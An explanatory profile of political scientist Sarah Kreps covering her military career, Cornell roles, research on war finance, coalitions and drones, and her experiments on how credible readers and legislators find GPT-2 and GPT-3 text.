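# Sarah Kreps: from Air Force officer to Cornell scholar of war, technology and democracy

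## Education, Air Force service and posts at Cornell

Sarah Kreps is an American political scientist at Cornell University who studies war, new technology and democratic government. She was an officer in the US Air Force before becoming an academic. People who work on AI policy read her work mainly for its early experiments, begun in cooperation with OpenAI, on whether the public and legislators can tell machine-written text from human writing.

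### Environmental science first

Kreps first studied the environment, taking a BA in environmental science and public policy at Harvard in 1998 and an MSc in environmental change and management at Oxford in 1999. Her other work around that time, according to her 2015 CV, included a 1996 fellowship at NASA's Ames research centre in California to study ultraviolet radiation and DNA, research posts in Paris and Geneva on the environment and health, and field research on the Nile. Her first journal article, in 1999, dealt with ageing populations and sustainable development. That September she gave a conference paper in Sardinia on water scarcity and European integration.

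She also entered the Air Force that year. Both degrees paired a technical field with the policy around it, as did her later work on drones and AI, so the change of subject may be less abrupt than it looks.

### Military and intelligence posts

Kreps served on active duty from 1999 to 2003. She was stationed at Hanscom Air Force Base in Massachusetts, where the Air Force manages many of its purchases of radar and other electronic systems. One of her two jobs there was acquisition officer for advanced surveillance technology. Acquisition officers establish what the service needs, contract with companies to build it, and monitor the cost and schedule until it arrives.

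Kreps was also a foreign area officer, a specialist who advises commanders on a region's politics and armed forces and deals with its militaries. She covered Europe and sub-Saharan Africa. In September 2002 she gave a paper in Mozambique on security cooperation in southern Africa.

From 2003 to 2005 she was chief of global analysis at the National Reconnaissance Office, which designs, builds and operates American spy satellites. Her task was to set out what technology space intelligence would need in future. Satellites take years to build, so planners must decide well in advance what they should be able to detect. During part of this time she also advised the British Ministry of Defence and NATO on "network-centric" operations, in which allied forces link their sensors and command posts so they can all act on the same information.

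Her last military post, in 2005 and 2006, was in the Air Force Reserve, whose members usually serve part-time. She worked for the Air Force's international affairs office on political-military affairs (relations with foreign governments and their armed forces) and on foreign military sales to Europe. These sales also involve diplomacy, because the buyer signs with the US government, which then obtains the weapons from the manufacturer. In the same period she led forecasting projects as a consultant to the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security.

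Accounts differ on whether the satellite job was military service. Brookings, the Washington think tank where she is now a fellow, describes the whole period from 2003 to 2006 as reserve duty. Kreps's own CV uses the word "Reserve" only for the 2005–06 post. Military personnel and civilians both work at the National Reconnaissance Office, so her job there could have been either. In a 2026 interview with The Progress Network, *Why AI and Drones Won’t Bring the Apocalypse*, she said she had moved to "the intelligence side of the military", which fits the Brookings account better.

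Kreps has traced her academic interests to her Air Force years. In a 2024 interview for TechCrunch's *Women in AI*, she recalled being an officer when the Air Force deployed the Predator drone, and working on radar and satellite systems. After four years of this work, she said, studying what new technologies mean for national security came naturally.

Her publication list suggests that she turned to drones slowly. The first article on them listed there dates from 2012, thirteen years after she joined the Air Force and five after her doctorate. Before then she wrote mostly about military coalitions, peacekeeping and attacks on nuclear facilities. Her intelligence work shows up earlier in her academic career. In 2007–08 she was academic lead of an intelligence training programme at Harvard's Kennedy School, and her article on how US intelligence estimates of Iran's nuclear programme had shifted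 won the journal *Intelligence and National Security*'s prize for the best publication of 2008.

### From Georgetown to a chair at Cornell

Kreps received her PhD in government from Georgetown University in 2007, with international relations and security studies as her fields. She held research fellowships at the American Institute for Contemporary German Studies in 2006, the University of Virginia's Miller Center in 2006–07, and Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs in 2007–08.

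Kreps joined Cornell's Department of Government as an assistant professor in 2008. In her 2015 CV, she dated her promotion to associate professor, which normally brings tenure, to 2013, while later biographical accounts put it in 2014. Both dates may refer to one promotion in the 2013–14 academic year, which she spent at the Council on Foreign Relations as a Stanton Nuclear Security Fellow, but this is a guess. She became a full professor in 2019, took up the John L. Wetherill chair in 2020, and chaired the department in 2021–22. She is also an adjunct professor at Cornell Law School, and she has held short appointments at Stanford's Hoover Institution (summer 2015) and West Point's Modern War Institute (2017–18).

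In 2013 she also won a National Science Foundation grant to run a survey experiment, the method behind much of her later work. A survey experiment is a poll in which the researcher randomly gives respondents different texts or facts. Because the assignment is random, the researcher can attribute differences between the groups' answers to what they read.

An ordinary poll cannot show whether legal objections to drone strikes reduce support for them. It might find that people who know the objections support the strikes less, but those people may have disliked the strikes to begin with. The 2013 grant funded Kreps's study with the political scientist Geoffrey Wallace on international law and public support for drone strikes. By October 2014 she was presenting research on support for humanitarian intervention at a University of Pennsylvania workshop on survey experiments. Such experiments are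 limited because participants read an argument once in a questionnaire, whereas in life they also hear opponents answer it and friends take sides.

Biographies also disagree about how many books she has written, mostly because they date from different times. Catholic University of America's *About Sarah Kreps* lists four, ending with *Taxing Wars* in 2018. Brookings and the Bitcoin Policy Institute list five, including *Social Media and International Relations* (2020). eCornell, Cornell's online teaching arm, lists eight, probably adding a textbook she joined as co-author, a volume she edited with the political scientist Douglas Kriner, and *Harnessing Disruption*, which it lists as forthcoming. Without the forthcoming book, the total is seven.

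### The Tech Policy Institute

Kreps became director of Cornell's Tech Policy Lab in 2020, a title listed in her author biography at The National Interest, a foreign-policy magazine. In 2022 she became director of the Tech Policy Institute in Cornell's Brooks School of Public Policy. In the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Meet the Fellows* interview, she said that her research had combined technology, national security and political science, and that the Tech Policy Institute "takes that work further" by helping policymakers and companies with the policy questions that new technologies raise.

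James Patton Rogers, a specialist on drone warfare, is the institute's executive director. Cornell University's press release *BTPI leads NATO policy work on drone warfare* (2024) calls Kreps co-director, although most other sources call her director.

The release concerns a project on the future of drones on land, at sea and in the air, which the institute runs with the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich. NATO's Science for Peace and Security Programme supports the project, and the institute received $65,000 for it in April 2024. The project aims to advise NATO members and partners on drones and defences against them.

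In November 2025, the Cornell Brooks School Tech Policy Institute (2025) announced that Craig Newmark Philanthropies had given $140,000 for a "Cyber Test Range", a facility for finding hidden vulnerabilities in critical hardware. Kreps became a co-principal investigator in 2024 on a study of threats to the semiconductor supply, with support from the US Department of Defense. The institute's seminars have covered AI in geopolitics, digital surveillance and the history of cybersecurity.

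By far the largest of these grants went to research on Bitcoin, the digital currency that runs without a central bank. TFTC, a Bitcoin media outlet, reported a $1 million project running from July 2024 into 2026, funded by the Human Rights Foundation and the Reynolds Foundation. The Cornell Brooks Tech Policy Institute says the project, its *Global Bitcoin Adoption Study*, includes more than 25,000 survey responses and 250 interviews across 25 countries.

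### Outside roles, and the Bitcoin connection

Kreps joined the Council on Foreign Relations, a membership organisation and think tank for American foreign policy, in 2007 and became a life member in 2012. The Council published her 2014 report on limiting the spread of armed drones. In 2019 she was a foreign policy adviser to Pete Buttigieg's campaign for the Democratic presidential nomination. Since 2020 she has been a nonresident senior fellow at Brookings, writing for it while working elsewhere.

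Her senior fellowship at the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which describes itself as a nonpartisan research organisation, overlaps with her work at Cornell. In an interview with the institute, she credited Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation with drawing her to the subject. He had seen a connection between Bitcoin and her book on war finance, in which she argued that borrowing hides the cost of war from voters. The argument is that governments would have to pay for wars openly if they could not create money or borrow without limit. She has since turned her attention to people in authoritarian countries who use Bitcoin to protect their savings from the state or inflation. The Human Rights Foundation then helped fund her study of how they use it.

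None of this makes the findings wrong, and the Cornell Brooks Tech Policy Institute has promised to publish anonymised data and its interview guides, which would let others check them. But the institute calls its research "neutral" while thanking the funders for their commitment to "financial freedom", and almost all the interview excerpts it displays come from people who like Bitcoin. It also describes Bitcoin as the first monetary system that people have adopted voluntarily, which is hard to reconcile with the use of gold, cowrie shells, or the US dollars that people in high-inflation countries have long hoarded against their governments' wishes.

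In January, Fedi (2026), a company whose app includes a Bitcoin wallet, announced a two-year study with Cornell and the Bitcoin Policy Institute on attitudes to financial privacy. In July, PR Newswire's *Financial Privacy Is Rare Common Ground Among Americans, National Survey Finds* (2026) reported the results of a survey of 2,200 American adults, 68% of whom wanted companies and governments either never to collect their financial data or to do so only with explicit consent each time. Republicans, Democrats and independents differed by only a few points on nearly every question.

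When respondents had to choose between privacy and crime prevention, 50% of Republicans and 51% of both Democrats and independents chose privacy. Kreps concluded that Americans across the political spectrum agree that their financial data belongs to them, but the numbers support only the narrower claim that all three groups were almost evenly divided on this choice.

The survey also included a variant of the survey experiment, in which respondents chose between imaginary payment services that differed in price, ease of use, merchant acceptance and handling of customers' data. Data sharing influenced their choices about as much as price and merchant acceptance did. Respondents' behaviour outside the survey was weaker evidence of concern about privacy, as 11% had used a VPN, which hides a user's internet traffic, and 4% had used the encrypted messaging app Signal. Kreps wrote the report with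 Renee Sorchik, whom the July release lists as affiliated with Cornell. Six months earlier, Fedi had introduced Sorchik as the Bitcoin Policy Institute's vice president of research.

Kreps told the Bitcoin Policy Institute that some advocates wrongly expect Bitcoin to do away with state money, when governments can still tax, enforce their laws and absorb financial inventions into their own systems. Asked in the same interview which misconception she hears most from colleagues, she cited the question of whether Bitcoin mining contributes to climate change, but did not explain what is mistaken about it. The concern has merit because mining uses a lot of electricity, much of it from fossil fuels, and Kreps, who has a degree in environmental science, might have been expected to address it.

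## Who pays for war and who sees it: coalitions, taxes and drones

Before she wrote about AI, Kreps mostly studied democratic accountability in wartime, meaning the ability of voters and legislatures to see what a government does and to reward or punish it. Immanuel Kant expected republics to be slow to go to war, because the citizens who had to consent would also have to fight and pay. Kreps studied what happens when leaders make these burdens smaller or harder to notice.

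### Allies, and when to wait for them

Her first book, *Coalitions of Convenience* (2011), is about American military interventions after the Cold War. The United States could have won most of them alone, yet it often spent months gathering partners and seeking approval from the United Nations. Kreps's explanation was more practical than that of scholars who attribute this to norms. One of them, the political scientist Martha Finnemore, argued in *The Purpose of Intervention* that governments had come to see intervening with other states, often with an international body's approval, as the legitimate way to use force.

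Coalition partners share the burden and make an operation look more legitimate. They also take time to recruit, and reluctant allies hold out for side payments, according to the bookseller Menrva Books' summary of *Coalitions of Convenience*. For Kreps, whether a coalition is worthwhile depends on the time horizon, or how much leaders value the future against the present, and the operational commitment, meaning the troops, money and years the mission is likely to need. A government facing an immediate threat will not wait for allies, but one without such a threat can take the time to recruit them and save its own strength. Long, expensive missions with no urgent threat should therefore produce coalitions, while short missions against an urgent threat should not.

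Haiti in 1994 is an example. Soldiers had overthrown the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in September 1991. Refugees set out for Florida, but the coup put the United States in no immediate danger, so the US government could wait. The Haitian army was weak and the invasion would be easy. Keeping order afterwards and building a police force would take far longer, so other countries' people and money would be useful.

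The UN Security Council authorised force in Haiti on 31 July 1994. Ten days earlier it had welcomed Russia's peacekeepers in Georgia, and many observers saw a bargain between the two votes, the kind of side payment Kreps's theory would predict. About 20,000 American troops landed that September, after the junta had agreed to step down, and a UN mission took over the following March. Kreps summed up her view of the intervention in the title of a 2007 article, "Unilateralism in Multilateral Clothes". The Americans supplied nearly all the force for the dangerous initial phase, and their partners mattered mainly during the slower peacekeeping that followed.

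NATO invoked its mutual-defence clause the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the United States, which saw the threat as urgent, declined to fight in Afghanistan through the alliance. It began bombing on 7 October with Britain as its main partner. NATO took command of the international security force there only in 2003, when the commitment had grown to holding and rebuilding the country.

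The theory is harder to apply to Iraq in 2003. Leaders who want a war have reason to call the threat urgent, so their public statements are poor evidence of their time horizon. If an analyst infers the short horizon from the decision to invade without UN approval, the explanation is circular. Kreps needs independent evidence of how officials saw the threat, such as records of private deliberations.

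In a rival account, which Beckley describes in *Roundtable 9-8*, the political scientist Stefano Recchia traced the search for UN and NATO approval to American generals, who dislike long "wars of choice" against countries that pose no imminent threat. Civilian officials who want to intervene must win the generals over by showing that other countries will share the work. The 2011 intervention in Libya fits this account well. The Pentagon's leaders opposed intervention and warned of long-term costs. President Obama decided in favour only on 17 March, after Britain, France and other allies had promised to take on most of the operation once the first strikes on Libya's air defences were over. The Security Council authorised force the same day.

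But Libya fits Kreps's theory too, since it posed no urgent threat and could have become a long commitment. A reviewer of Recchia's work for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of diplomacy and security, also asked why the Defense Department should have more influence than the State Department, and pointed out that if both prefer to act with partners, either department's preference could explain the outcome. Cases in which generals were keen on a long, optional war or reluctant about an urgent one could distinguish the two theories, but there are few of either.

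### The war tax that disappeared

A government can shift part of a war's cost to coalition partners or, by borrowing, to future taxpayers, many of whom have no vote when the war begins. In *Taxing Wars* (2018), Kreps argued that a war tax shows people what a war costs and leads them to ask whether the war is worth it, while borrowing removes that prompt. The H-Diplo/ISSF summary of the book describes the result as "No draft, no tax, no protest," adding the end of conscription to the argument about taxes.

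The book is mainly a history of wars from the naval Quasi-War with France of 1798–1800 to Afghanistan and Iraq, as listed in Law & Liberty's *Let's Get Real about War*, with surveys and experiments from the United States, Britain and France near the end. Kreps calls the older pattern the "Liberty Bond" war, in which leaders appealed to patriotism and raised taxes. The Second World War is her model case. She calls Iraq and Afghanistan "Hide-and-Seek" wars. Tankel, in *Book Review Roundtable*, notes that the Bush administration cut taxes during both wars and funded them entirely with debt.

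Kreps gave two reasons for the change. First, the United States has fought only limited wars since 1945, with narrower aims and a fraction of the country's resources, and people are less willing to make sacrifices for them. Second, peacetime taxes stayed high after the Second World War to fund pensions, health care and other programmes that voters value. Voters came to feel that they already paid enough for both defence and welfare, which Kreps called a "ceiling effect". This creates what she called an "impossible trinity", in which a leader at war needs more money for defence, wants to protect social programmes and cannot raise taxes. Leaders can postpone the choice by borrowing.

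The Korean and Vietnam wars don't fit this history well. Congress raised taxes substantially in 1950 and 1951 to pay for the Korean War, and it added a 10% surcharge to income tax in 1968, during the Vietnam War. Both were limited wars, and the public turned against both, as Kreps's argument would predict. But tens of thousands of Americans died in each, and the government was drafting men, so nobody can tell from these wars alone how much of the opposition came from the taxes.

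An experiment can separate the effect of war taxes on public support from the effect of casualties. In *Borrowing Support for War* (2017), Gustavo Flores-Macías, a political scientist also at Cornell, and Kreps ran survey experiments in the United States and Britain to compare support for wars funded by taxes and by debt. Support was around 15% lower when the money came from taxes, according to Peace Science Digest's *War Finance Methods and Public Support for War*, and the gap held across parties, types of conflict and both countries. The agreement across parties counts against the idea that only people who dislike taxes in general were driving the result.

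Kreps's argument depends on taxpayers looking harder at a war's aims, progress and chances, but a drop in support does not by itself show that they did. The respondents may simply have disliked the idea of paying. A better test would measure whether people who read about a war tax then seek more information about the war, or become better at telling a promising war from a hopeless one. If they only become more hostile to every war, taxation restrains war but does not improve people's judgement of it.

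The experiment may also understate the effect of borrowing, because it told respondents about the debt, which few people notice in ordinary life. Anthony Dworkin of the European Council on Foreign Relations, who also contributed to the Tankel roundtable, cites Kreps's observation that Americans often disapprove of war debt as much as war taxes but notice the debt less.

In *How Debt Finance Leads to War and Defense Spending*, an interview with Kreps for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Grossmann went further, suggesting it "may be no coincidence" that the United States was using force abroad and raising defence spending while putting the bill on the "national credit card". This claim is about leaders, so a survey of voters cannot establish it. Leaders could have at least four motives for borrowing, including fear of scrutiny.

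Party politics also matters, and the best evidence comes from Kreps herself. In "Political Parties at War" (2013), she and Flores-Macías examined American war finance from 1789 to 2010 and found that differences between the parties over taxation did much to explain whether the country taxed, borrowed or printed money. They estimated statistically what made a war tax more likely, analysed congressional votes on war-tax bills, and studied the Civil War in detail.

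In an article for Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain their research, the two authors explained why each party tries to protect its own supporters even in wartime. A war needs so much revenue that the choice of who pays can outlast the war by decades. Annual federal spending rose from $8.8 billion in 1940 to $98.3 billion in 1945, and the tax base grew by 1,000% in five years.

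The Bush tax cuts cannot originally have been meant to hide the cost of war, although they look as if they were. George W. Bush campaigned on them in 2000 and signed the first of them in June 2001, before the United States went to war. His administration may have been glad later that voters did not feel the cost of Iraq.

Leaders may also borrow to protect domestic programmes. Lyndon Johnson put off asking for a Vietnam tax partly because he feared Congress would cut his social programmes in exchange. There is also an economic case for borrowing, because a war is a temporary expense, and sharp tax rises followed by sharp cuts do more damage than a small rise spread over many years. Frederico Bartels of the Heritage Foundation, another contributor to the Tankel roundtable, cites the political scientists Kenneth Schultz and Barry Weingast, who saw the ability to borrow as one of democracy's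 advantages in a long rivalry such as the Cold War.

Some politicians saw the link that Kreps describes. In 2009 David Obey, chair of the House Appropriations Committee, proposed a surtax to pay for the war in Afghanistan, saying that military families should not bear the sacrifice alone. The Democratic leadership did not take it up. The episode supports the claim that war taxes are politically dangerous, but it does not show which danger the leadership had in mind.

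Bartels also disputed the phrase "the decline of democracy" in the subtitle of *Taxing Wars*. If voters want defence, welfare and no new taxes, he argued, then politicians who borrow are doing what voters want. This is a fair point only if voters know what they have chosen, and elsewhere in his review he argued that they do not. He wrote that Americans were paying about 80 cents in tax for every dollar the federal government spent, and that the budget had become too obscure for most people to follow. He criticised Kreps for leaving out the Overseas Contingency Operations account, through which Congress funded the wars outside the normal defence budget. The account would have been useful evidence for her, since it shows that the way a government budgets can hide a war's cost whether it taxes or borrows.

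Dworkin's more basic objection is that cheap money may explain why voters let a war continue, but not why a president wants to continue it. He thinks presidents often fight on because they fear voters will blame them if they stop, which implies that voters are paying attention. In Kreps's own account, Johnson escalated in Vietnam because he did not want to be remembered as the man who lost it. John Schuessler, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, said wars continue because of American strategy since 1945, which has aimed at dominance and so has required the country to prove its resolve in places that matter little to its own safety.

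Voters have also punished leaders for a war fought without a tax to pay for it. Dworkin points to the 2008 election, in which one analysis of polls found that the Iraq War contributed more than any other factor to Obama's victory. By then the war had lasted five years and more than 4,000 American troops had died. This check on leaders came late and depended on casualties, so a weapon that puts no American at risk would weaken it too.

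### Force without pilots

Kreps made this argument with the philosopher John Kaag, first in articles from 2012 and then in *Drone Warfare* (2014). They borrowed the term "moral hazard" from economics, where it means the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the loss or the loss is hidden, as when a fully insured driver may park less carefully. Kaag and Kreps argued that a president who can kill a suspected militant without risking a pilot will order strikes that he would not have ordered otherwise, and that Congress and the public have little reason to object when no troops die. One of their comparisons was Plato's story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and soon uses it to seize a kingdom.

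The War Powers Resolution requires a president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves them. In June 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that it could continue its operations in Libya, which included Predator drone strikes, without that approval. It argued that the operations did not count as hostilities under the resolution, partly because they carried no serious threat of American casualties.

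The hazard predates drones. In 1998 President Clinton fired cruise missiles at Afghanistan and Sudan, and in 1999 NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days without losing anyone in combat. Drones made it possible to carry out such attacks cheaply, for years and in several countries at once. Kreps's *Drones: What Everyone Needs to Know* (2016) explained the subject to general readers and also covered civilian drones.

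Defenders of drones compare them with the alternatives. A drone operator can watch a house for hours and call off the strike if a child walks in. The pilot of a fast jet usually cannot do this, and a cruise missile's crew never can. A ground raid may end in a firefight in a crowded street. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that if a drone can carry out a justified mission as well as a piloted aircraft, a commander has a duty to use the drone, because it is wrong to risk a pilot's life unnecessarily.

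Both sides could be right, because Strawser's comparison is about a single strike, while Kaag and Kreps were concerned with how many strikes there would be. If drones halved the civilian deaths per strike but led a government to strike three times as often, total civilian deaths would rise by half. Settling the disagreement would require knowing how many of the strikes would have gone ahead with other weapons, which nobody can observe directly.

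The number of non-combatants killed is disputed. In July 2016 the US government reported 473 strikes outside areas of active fighting between 2009 and 2015, and estimated that they had killed between 64 and 116 non-combatants. Independent organisations' estimates ranged from about 200 to about 900. In 2019 President Trump ended the requirement to publish such figures each year. Kaag and Kreps also warned against treating precision as an answer to the moral question. A missile can hit the man the operator chose even when the operator has mistaken a farmer for a combatant.

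### What Americans say when someone mentions the law

American support for drone strikes held steady in polls from 2011 to 2014, seemingly unaffected by legal criticism, but Kreps suspected that this was due to how the questions were worded. In an article for Good Authority, she pointed out that pollsters usually adopted the government's view of who was being hit by asking about strikes on "suspected terrorists", and that they left out whether the strikes were legal.

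She tested this with a survey experiment published in 2014. It varied whether strikes met two rules of the laws of war: distinction, which forbids attacks aimed at civilians, and proportionality, which forbids civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain. It also varied whether domestic or international law authorised the strikes. Each factor had three versions, which made nine combinations. Legal doubts lowered support for the strikes. The mix of Democrats and Republicans in the sample could have skewed the result, so Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace, writing for the legal site Just Security, recalculated it using the Pew Research Center's 2014 party shares, 48% Democratic and 39% Republican. The recalculation increased their confidence in the finding.

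Kreps and Wallace then ran a larger study of about 2,000 American adults in September 2013, which they described in OpenGlobalRights' *International law and US public support for drone strikes* and published as *International law, military effectiveness, and public support for drone strikes* (2016). Respondents read arguments about whether the strikes were legal or effective, and the study compared the influence of international organisations with that of the US government. Some of the legal objections lowered support. According to Peace Science Digest's *International Influence on U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes*, international organisations citing legal principles moved opinion more than the government did by claiming the strikes were legal and effective.

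This result is surprising because critics often describe the public as indifferent to foreign opinion. It also resembles the finding on war taxes, since people respond to both expense and broken rules when they are told about them. The evidence for the moral hazard argument is less direct. A critic writing in openDemocracy's *When it comes to drones, do Americans really care about international law* objected that Kreps and Wallace had not asked whether people supported drones over other options, and had not explained why people cared about international law. The first omission matters here because testing the moral hazard argument requires a comparison. A researcher would have to describe the same mission with a drone, a piloted aircraft and ground troops, and see whether support rose as the risk to Americans fell.

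*International approval shapes public perceptions of drone warfare* (Hanchett, 2022) describes a survey by Kreps and two Cornell doctoral students, Paul Lushenko and Shyam Raman. Respondents supported drone strikes more, and considered them more legitimate, when a body such as the United Nations had approved them. In *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022), Lushenko proposed that people judge a strike by the combination of its purpose, tactical or strategic, and whether the country sets its own limits on civilian harm or accepts limits agreed with others.

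The UN result could be good or bad for accountability. Voters may take approval from abroad as a sign that someone independent has examined a strike. It may also reassure them enough that they stop examining the strike themselves, in which case a coalition would reduce public scrutiny of a drone campaign, as borrowing does for a war budget.

### Who else can object

If voters seldom see the burdens of war, other people may have to act for them. *Checking the Costs of War*, which Kreps edited with Douglas Kriner, covers this problem as part of a wider look at accountability in American foreign policy since 2001. Kreps had spent years describing how presidents escape the public's attention, and Kriner had found in *After the Rubicon* (2010) that Congress restrains presidents more than its record of formal votes suggests. Congress rarely cuts off money for a war, but its hearings, critical speeches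 and failed bills make it politically harder for presidents to keep fighting, and Kriner found that they tended to shorten American military operations.

Kriner's mechanism is the most hopeful reply to *Taxing Wars* because it needs neither a tax nor a draft. But it depends on members of Congress thinking a hearing is worth their time, and they are less likely to think so when their constituents have forgotten the war.

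## Social media, AI-written text and democracy

Kreps's work on war dealt mostly with governments that hide its costs. Around 2019 she began studying a different threat to accountability, which is that some of what voters and legislators read comes from people trying to mislead them.

### Why open societies make easier targets

In *Social Media and International Relations* (2020), Kreps argued that social media favours autocracies. People use it to make sense of complicated foreign-policy questions, and it can amplify a piece of information enough to shift public support. In a democracy anyone can join the discussion, including foreign agents posing as local voters, as Russian operatives did before the 2016 American election. An autocracy can censor posts or cut off access at home, which helps it stay in power, and still post what it likes abroad.

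*The Political Effects of Social Media Platforms on Different Regime Types* (2021), an article that cites Kreps's work as a starting point, argues that the effect of social media also depends on how strong the state is, and that the platforms strengthen strong autocracies but destabilise weak ones. Social media has helped Russia's rulers, for example, but it also fuelled the 2011 revolution in Egypt.

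According to Insight Turkey's review of *Social Media and International Relations*, Kreps saw blocking the internet as a sign that a regime is weak. But the reviewer noted that she mostly limited her study to the United States and did not compare countries, which would be necessary to show whether autocracies gain on balance from social media.

### How Kreps came to test GPT-2

Russia's 2016 campaign needed people to write its posts. In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model. Language models are AI systems trained to predict text, which enables them to write it. Given a headline or an opening paragraph, GPT-2 would continue in the same style.

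OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse, so it released the model in stages, from smallest to largest, while partners studied misuse. The first version, released in February, had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full version, with about 1.5 billion, came out in November.

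Kreps and Miles McCain, founder of the transparency group Politiwatch, tested the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that summer and published the results in *Foreign Affairs*. In August, OpenAI named them as research partners and cited their findings as a reason for caution. Cornell was one of four partner institutions. The others studied how extremists might use GPT-2, whether its text was biased, and whether software could detect that text.

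Anyone could download the model used in the first survey, but testing the larger versions before their release required special access. In the disclosure attached to the resulting journal article, *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), Kreps, McCain and Miles Brundage state that OpenAI gave them early access under a non-disclosure agreement, that Kreps paid for the research from her own research funds, and that Brundage worked for OpenAI. They published their data and code, which lets others check the analysis.

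### The North Korean ship

*Not Your Father's Bots*, Majalla's reprint of the *Foreign Affairs* article, describes how Kreps and McCain gave GPT-2 the first two paragraphs of a *New York Times* story about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. They generated 20 continuations and kept the three that seemed most convincing. Five hundred people then read the real opening, followed by either one of those three or the rest of the real story.

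Eighty-three percent of people who read the real story found it credible, compared with 72% for the most credible GPT-2 text and 58% for the least credible. About a quarter of the real story's readers said they would share it on social media, and a similar proportion of those who read the least credible GPT-2 text said they would share that.

OpenAI summarised this by saying that people found GPT-2's samples almost as convincing as the *Times*. However, the 72% was for the highest-scoring of three texts that the researchers had picked from 20, and every reader first saw two paragraphs of genuine journalism. Kreps and McCain defended the selection by arguing that a disinformation campaign using this model would also have to throw out the nonsense. That is fair, but someone would have to read 20 texts to find three, which reduces the labour that automation saves.

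The groups were also small. The *Appendix* (2020) to the journal article lists 125 people for each text, so the 11-point gap between 83% and 72% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The true gap could have been anywhere from almost nothing to around 20 points.

There were also factual errors in the three texts. One has Ted Lieu, a real congressman, chairing a "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee", which does not exist. Another explains "DPRK", the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. The appendix lists both mistakes as examples of what the researchers filtered out, yet both are in texts that respondents read. This makes the scores more striking, but it also suggests that many respondents, whom the researchers recruited on Amazon's paid-task site Mechanical Turk, were skimming. The result may still be realistic, since people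 skim real news too, but it is better evidence of how people read than of how well GPT-2 wrote.

The researchers then repeated the test with the two larger versions and 100 people per text. In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, Kreps, McCain and Brundage reported that readers found the 355-million model's text much less credible than the *Times* story. Readers rated the larger models' texts as credible as the *Times* story and, in one case, more credible. The article concluded that people are largely unable to tell AI-written from human text, although the researchers had asked readers whether the story was credible, not who had written it.

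### What happened without a human editor

A separate experiment dealt with the selection problem. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three models, and a program removed stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the October 2019 results. Larger models scored higher, with averages of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 from smallest to largest.

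Many readers said they could not follow the story's logic, and one complained that it described two nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some suspected fake news, but none of them said they thought a machine had written it. Those October results include no real article for comparison, so they show that unedited GPT-2 text could pass as news but not how close it came to a real article.

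These findings first gave OpenAI a reason to withhold the full model and then a reason to release it. When OpenAI released it in November, its report noted Kreps and McCain's finding that the largest version was only slightly more credible than the one before it. The difference was not statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that there was none, and the researchers expected it to become significant with more respondents. A better argument for release was that other groups had already replicated GPT-2, so withholding it would not have kept the technology from anyone for long.

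### Credible but not persuasive

The remaining experiment used stories about immigration, on which Americans already had firm views. The researchers took them from the left-leaning *Huffington Post*, the right-leaning Fox News and the centrist Associated Press. Respondents read the original, a GPT-2 version, or a GPT-2 version with a disclaimer about its origin.

Democrats found the *Huffington Post* story most credible and Republicans the Fox story, although neither carried its outlet's name. The disclaimer lowered both groups' trust in the *Huffington Post* story. It did not change Democrats' view of the Fox story, which they hardly believed to begin with.

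None of the stories changed what people thought about immigration, either by winning over opponents or by provoking a backlash. This is hard to reconcile with Insight Turkey's account of Kreps's book, published four months earlier. According to that account, she concludes that machine-written news may change attitudes more than other news does.

In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain argued that propaganda can work without changing anyone's mind. They wrote that Russia's Internet Research Agency wanted to entrench the views Americans already held, and that a propagandist can also produce so much noise that people stop listening.

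This is a reasonable account of what propagandists want, but the immigration experiment gives it little support. If one story could entrench people's views, those who read a story from their own side should have become at least slightly more extreme, and they did not. Repeated exposure might still have that effect. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied exposure outside the laboratory in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, matching survey answers to the posts in people's feeds in 2016. They found no meaningful relationship between seeing the Russian accounts' posts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. Neither study measured whether people had stopped believing the news, so neither rules out the noise hypothesis.

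### Letters to 7,200 legislators

In 2020 Kreps and Douglas Kriner, who had worked with her on war and Congress, ran a field experiment (a randomised test on people acting in their ordinary roles) on state legislators. They used GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2, to write to the legislators.

Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health, policing and taxes. Kreps and Kriner gave GPT-3 twelve of these letters as examples and used it to generate 100 new ones for each position on each issue, according to Blackwood's *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (2023). They invented names for the fictional constituents from common first names and surnames, and called about 30 legislative offices beforehand to find out how much email would look normal. They sent 32,398 emails to roughly 7,200 legislators, about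 five each, as they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*.

Legislators answered 17.3% of the human letters and 15.4% of GPT-3's. If half the letters were GPT-3's, its roughly 16,000 letters drew about 300 fewer replies than the human ones. Reply rates were nearly identical on gun control and health, and GPT-3 did slightly but not significantly better on education. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, its reply rate was about four percentage points lower. Kreps and Kriner called this "only" 4%, but if human letters on those issues drew replies at about the average rate, offices answered nearly a quarter fewer of GPT-3's letters, apparently because something in them put people off.

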